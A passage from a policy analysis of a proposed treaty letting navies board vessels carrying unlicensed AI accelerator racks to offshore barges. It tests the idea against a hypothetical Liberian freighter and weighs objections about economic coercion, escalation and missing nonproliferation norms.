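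### A test case: 340 racks on a Liberian freighter

In a hypothetical case, a Liberian-flagged freighter is carrying 340 racks in 34 containers to an empty barge 250 nautical miles from the nearest coast and beyond all national zones. The racks are worth about $1 billion, have a capacity of 61,200 H100-equivalents and would draw 45 megawatts. Their European owner bought them legally and loaded them in South Korea. An employee of the shipping agent has told American officials where the racks are going, and an American destroyer finds the freighter 150 nautical miles from the barge.

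Under present law, the destroyer's crew can do very little. The freighter has a valid flag, so they have no right of visit. Neither the American boarding agreement with Liberia nor the 2005 SUA Protocol, which Liberia has not joined, covers racks for a commercial AI cluster. American export rules generally would not require a license for this sale.

Liberia could still permit the boarding as a favor to Washington. The Americans would open the containers and find exactly what the informant described, but they would have no legal authority to seize it, and the freighter would reach the barge about half a day late.

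Now suppose that the United States, Liberia and South Korea have all joined the new agreement and made it a crime to supply an unlicensed cluster. Nobody gave notice of the shipment, so South Korean customs should have stopped the racks. But the exporter declared them as air-conditioning equipment, and they are now on the freighter, which is travelling at 15 knots.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
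| Start | The destroyer's officers find no notice in the registry, and Washington sends Liberia a request with a summary of the evidence. |
| 4 hours | Liberia has not answered. The freighter is 90 nautical miles from the barge, and the Americans may board. |
| 7 hours | The boarding party has opened three containers and matched the serial numbers to racks recorded in South Korea. |
| 8 hours | Washington reports the find and the 72-hour hold begins. |
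| Day 3 | Liberia authorizes the Americans to escort the ship to a member's port. |
| Day 6 | The ship arrives and port workers unload the 34 containers. The freighter is free to leave. |
| Day 20 | A review panel decides whether the seizure was lawful. |

The agreement works here because Liberia accepted the rules before anyone asked it about a particular ship. It would also leave the owner better off than wartime capture would, since the owner could still sell the racks. But without the informant, the destroyer would probably never have looked for the freighter, because 34 containers of air-conditioning equipment are not suspicious.

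#### With a Russian flag

If the freighter is Russian and Russia has not joined the agreement, the agreement gives the Americans no right to board, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never accepted it. The Americans could ask Russia for permission, but Russia would probably refuse and might send an escort.

MIRI's draft claims authority to act against non-members. It cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the speed of the threat may require governments to act first. This argument would be hard to apply to the freighter, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and even governments that accept self-defense before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent. Racks still in crates and weeks away from operation do not pose an imminent attack. The draft also commits its members not to treat Protective Actions as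 provocative, but Russia would have made no such promise.

The members could still act on land. South Korea could prosecute the exporter, and the registry could bar the owner from buying more accelerators. This approach would be weaker against China, which makes accelerators itself and could load them in its own ports.

#### With the racks already installed

In the last version, the operator installs all 340 racks in a shipyard and a tug tows out the completed barge, so the racks are not cargo in the ordinary sense. A boarding agreement would have to cover equipment installed aboard any floating craft, because one limited to accelerators "shipped to" a cluster would miss these racks. It should also treat a departure for a new site as a transfer that requires notice, even if the owner stays the same.

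Under that wording, a Liberian-flagged barge would be easier to stop than the freighter, because at 5 knots it would cover only 20 nautical miles in the four hours the Americans waited for an answer. But the boarding party would have to bring in the whole barge, including generators that may be lawful, to a port with a suitable berth, rather than take only some of the containers.

The operator could have a legitimate reason for the tow. For example, the owner of a barge licensed for a coastal site in Indonesia might say it was moving to another in the Philippines. Notice would have to include the destination and route, and a departure from the route would give the members grounds to board. An operator who reached the high seas before anyone noticed would be running an unlicensed cluster, so the agreement should make running one a separate ground for boarding.

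### Objections

Boardings would mostly involve small freighters and supply vessels that had left the usual routes. Navies would seldom need to stop large container ships, because a ship carrying 12,000 containers is going to a port, where customs officers can remove the suspect ones, and it would not stop beside a barge in the open ocean. Shipping companies would still complain about delays to lawful trade, and the complaint would be justified if navies did stop large ships to look for a few racks, since a single delay could affect thousands of other customers. A narrow cargo list would also probably leave nearly all of the electronics trade alone, since Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

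Governments could avoid many boardings if accelerators could not run without a valid license. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips with mechanisms that could be used to prove how their owners were using them, and suggests pairing such mechanisms with limits on supply to non-members. But Scher and colleagues estimate that secure versions of these mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and millions of existing accelerators lack them.

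Economic coercion is a more serious concern. The US government could use a boarding agreement to hold up a competitor's hardware while approving the same equipment for an American firm. American companies design most of the world's accelerators, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes two successive US administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. Belfield expects a related complaint that the Secure Chips Agreement would divide countries into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many accelerators, might object for this reason.

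Equal thresholds, automatic licenses for operators who met published conditions, and a panel that could order compensation would discourage abuse, but a country with the largest navy and the best intelligence would still have an advantage. Smaller countries would be right to insist on seats on the panel before joining the agreement.

Rivals might also copy the practice without its safeguards. China could announce its own licensing rule and stop ships carrying accelerators from Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. A boarding under the agreement would not set a precedent for this, because the flag state would have consented, but a seizure without consent would. If both countries joined the agreement, the United States would also have to accept Chinese inspectors aboard American-flagged ships. It has so far declined to give other navies advance permission to board under the SUA Protocol.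 If it would not accept boardings of its own ships, it would have little standing to demand them from Liberia.

Escalation is a serious risk whenever a navy acts without consent. Russia sent a fighter jet when Estonia tried to stop the *Jaguar*, and it might do more to protect a $1 billion cargo. The MIRI team accepts some danger of conflict because it believes an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war. If the team is right and a particular cluster could produce such a system, a confrontation at sea could be less dangerous than letting the hardware through.

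But an unlicensed cluster would not necessarily be about to produce a superintelligence. The racks in the test case could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations per training run in about four and a half hours. Scher and colleagues deliberately set that limit below the level used for leading models in 2025, and companies had already trained dozens of models above it without a catastrophe. Breaking the limit may justify fines, a supply ban or a boarding with consent, but it is weak grounds for firing on a Russian ship. The agreement should forbid members from using force against a non-member's vessel merely because the barge has no license.

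The most damaging objection is that governments have no agreed norm against the spread of AI hardware like the one against weapons proliferation. They are competing to build large AI clusters themselves. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the US decision to sell H200 accelerators to China, whose companies had been the main target of American controls. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should stop a shipment to a barge when the US sells similar hardware to its chief rival.

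Supporters can answer that a norm need not oppose the hardware trade itself. Most countries allow the sale of medicines but punish people who sell them without a license. A rule against large clusters that nobody can inspect might attract governments that disagree about almost everything else in AI policy, including how dangerous AI is. Governments would still have to adopt that rule before the boardings began. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and if governments signed a boarding agreement without a licensing rule, the destroyer's crew would find 340 racks that no rule prohibited.
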